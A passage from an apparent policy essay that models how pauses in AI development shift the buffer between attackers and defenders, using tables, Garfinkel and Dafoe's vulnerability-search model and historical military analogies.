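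A developer can give defenders a head start by restricting access to a strong model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, which Pimpale cites as a demonstration that AI can discover software weaknesses. The head start lasts until someone releases an equally capable model without restrictions. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models in early 2026 was four months. A head start of that length would give defenders time for a repair that takes three months but not one that takes a year, however much better the leading model is.

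The effect of a pause on the buffer depends on who pauses. Suppose defenders rely on the leader's models, attackers rely on the follower's, and the follower is seven months behind and learns nothing from the leader. The table shows the effect of a six-month pause.

| Who pauses | Buffer for a capability the leader has just reached | Buffer for later capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 months | 7 months |
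| Only the leader | 7 months | 1 month |
| Only the follower | 13 months | 13 months |
| Both | 13 months | 7 months |

If only the leader pauses, defenders still have seven months to prepare for existing capabilities but lose almost all their warning of the next ones. If the leader paused for more than seven months, attackers would get new capabilities first. A mutual pause gives defenders six extra months once and doesn't change later buffers. If the follower normally learns from the leader, it slows down when the leader stops, so the leader's pause would also lengthen the buffer for existing capabilities.

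No buffer lasts indefinitely, because reproducing a given level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, as Toner points out. Something that first requires a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. This is also why *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) urges governments to prepare for the harm as well as control who has the technology. Control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

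Toner doubts that adaptation will be enough if AI advances very quickly, because society might have to deal with several new threats at once. During a seven-month buffer, capability grows about twofold if it doubles every six months and elevenfold if it doubles every two months. In the faster case, defenders have to prepare for much more growth in the same time.

### Growth that favours attack first and defence later

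The offense-defense balance is how easily an attacker can overcome a defender, given the resources each has. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that it can shift even when both sides' resources grow at the same rate. In their models of ground invasions and of searches for software flaws, this growth favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Imagine a program with 100 undiscovered flaws. The attacker and defender search independently, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to be left with

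A × (100 − D) / 100

When each side finds 20 of the 100 flaws, the attacker is left with 16, because the two sides have mostly found different flaws. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100.

The effect of a pause therefore depends on when it happens. The next table assumes that pausing halves the number of flaws a side finds.

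| Flaws each side would find without a pause | Left to the attacker, no pause | Only the defender paused | Only the attacker paused | Both paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 18 | 8 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 | 13 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 | 50 | 5 | 25 |

A mutual pause at the early stage protects the defender by delaying the rise in successful attacks, but at the late stage it delays the point at which the defender becomes safe. If only the defender pauses, the harm is small early on but large later, when the attacker is finding almost every vulnerability. The defender could reduce this harm by running its existing models for longer.

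It is unclear which stage real software has reached. In the model, nobody adds new flaws, but in practice developers write new code all the time. Software reaches the late stage only if defenders find flaws faster than developers create them. Garfinkel and Dafoe also show that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may happen more often as automated tools replace people.

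Ground invasions follow the same pattern because a small army cannot defend a whole border. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have extended the line. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, an attacker needs twice the defender's concentration of troops to break through. An attacker of equal size then has no chance once the defender can hold every point at half the maximum useful concentration.

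Missile defence is probably an exception. Interceptors interfere with each other, which limits how many a defender can use at once, so growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker. A mutual pause in such a competition would help the defender at any stage. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure whether swarms of defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate, could eventually close every gap.

### One six-month pause in all four cases

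The two equal rivals again have capabilities that start at 1 and double every six months, and one pauses for six months. In the threshold case, a country whose capability reaches 100 can disarm its rival. In the time case, each new AI capability exposes weaknesses that take four months to repair. Attackers use the rival's models, while the paused country's defenders use their own country's.

The last column adds diffusion, on the assumption that the paused developer does its own research as fast as the rival and also closes the gap by learning at the rate used in the earlier growth examples (φ = 1 a year). All dates count from the start of the pause.

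| What matters | Measure | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio gap (m = 2) | Rival's chance of winning | 80% at every date after the pause | 67% after one year, 51% after four |
| Absolute gap (k = 0.04) | Rival's chance of winning | 52% after one year, 99% after four | 51% after one year, 54% after four |
| Threshold at 100 | Time during which only the rival can disarm the other side | 6 months | About 8 days |
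| Calendar lag | Time for which each new weakness stays open | 10 months | 7 months after one year, 4 after four |

Without a pause, each weakness would stay open for the four months it takes to repair. The pause extends this by six months for every new capability, unless the paused developer learns from its rival. The threshold produces a single six-month window, which opens about 40 months after the pause began. This window matters only if the rival has the forces to attack in that time and the other side has not already protected its weapons.

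Learning removes most of the disadvantage in three of the cases. The absolute gap still grows, from 1.2 units after one year to 3.9 after four, because capability grows faster than learning closes the gap. If growth continued at the same rate, the rival's chance of winning under the difference formula would still reach 99 per cent, but it would take about 13 years from the start of the pause instead of four.
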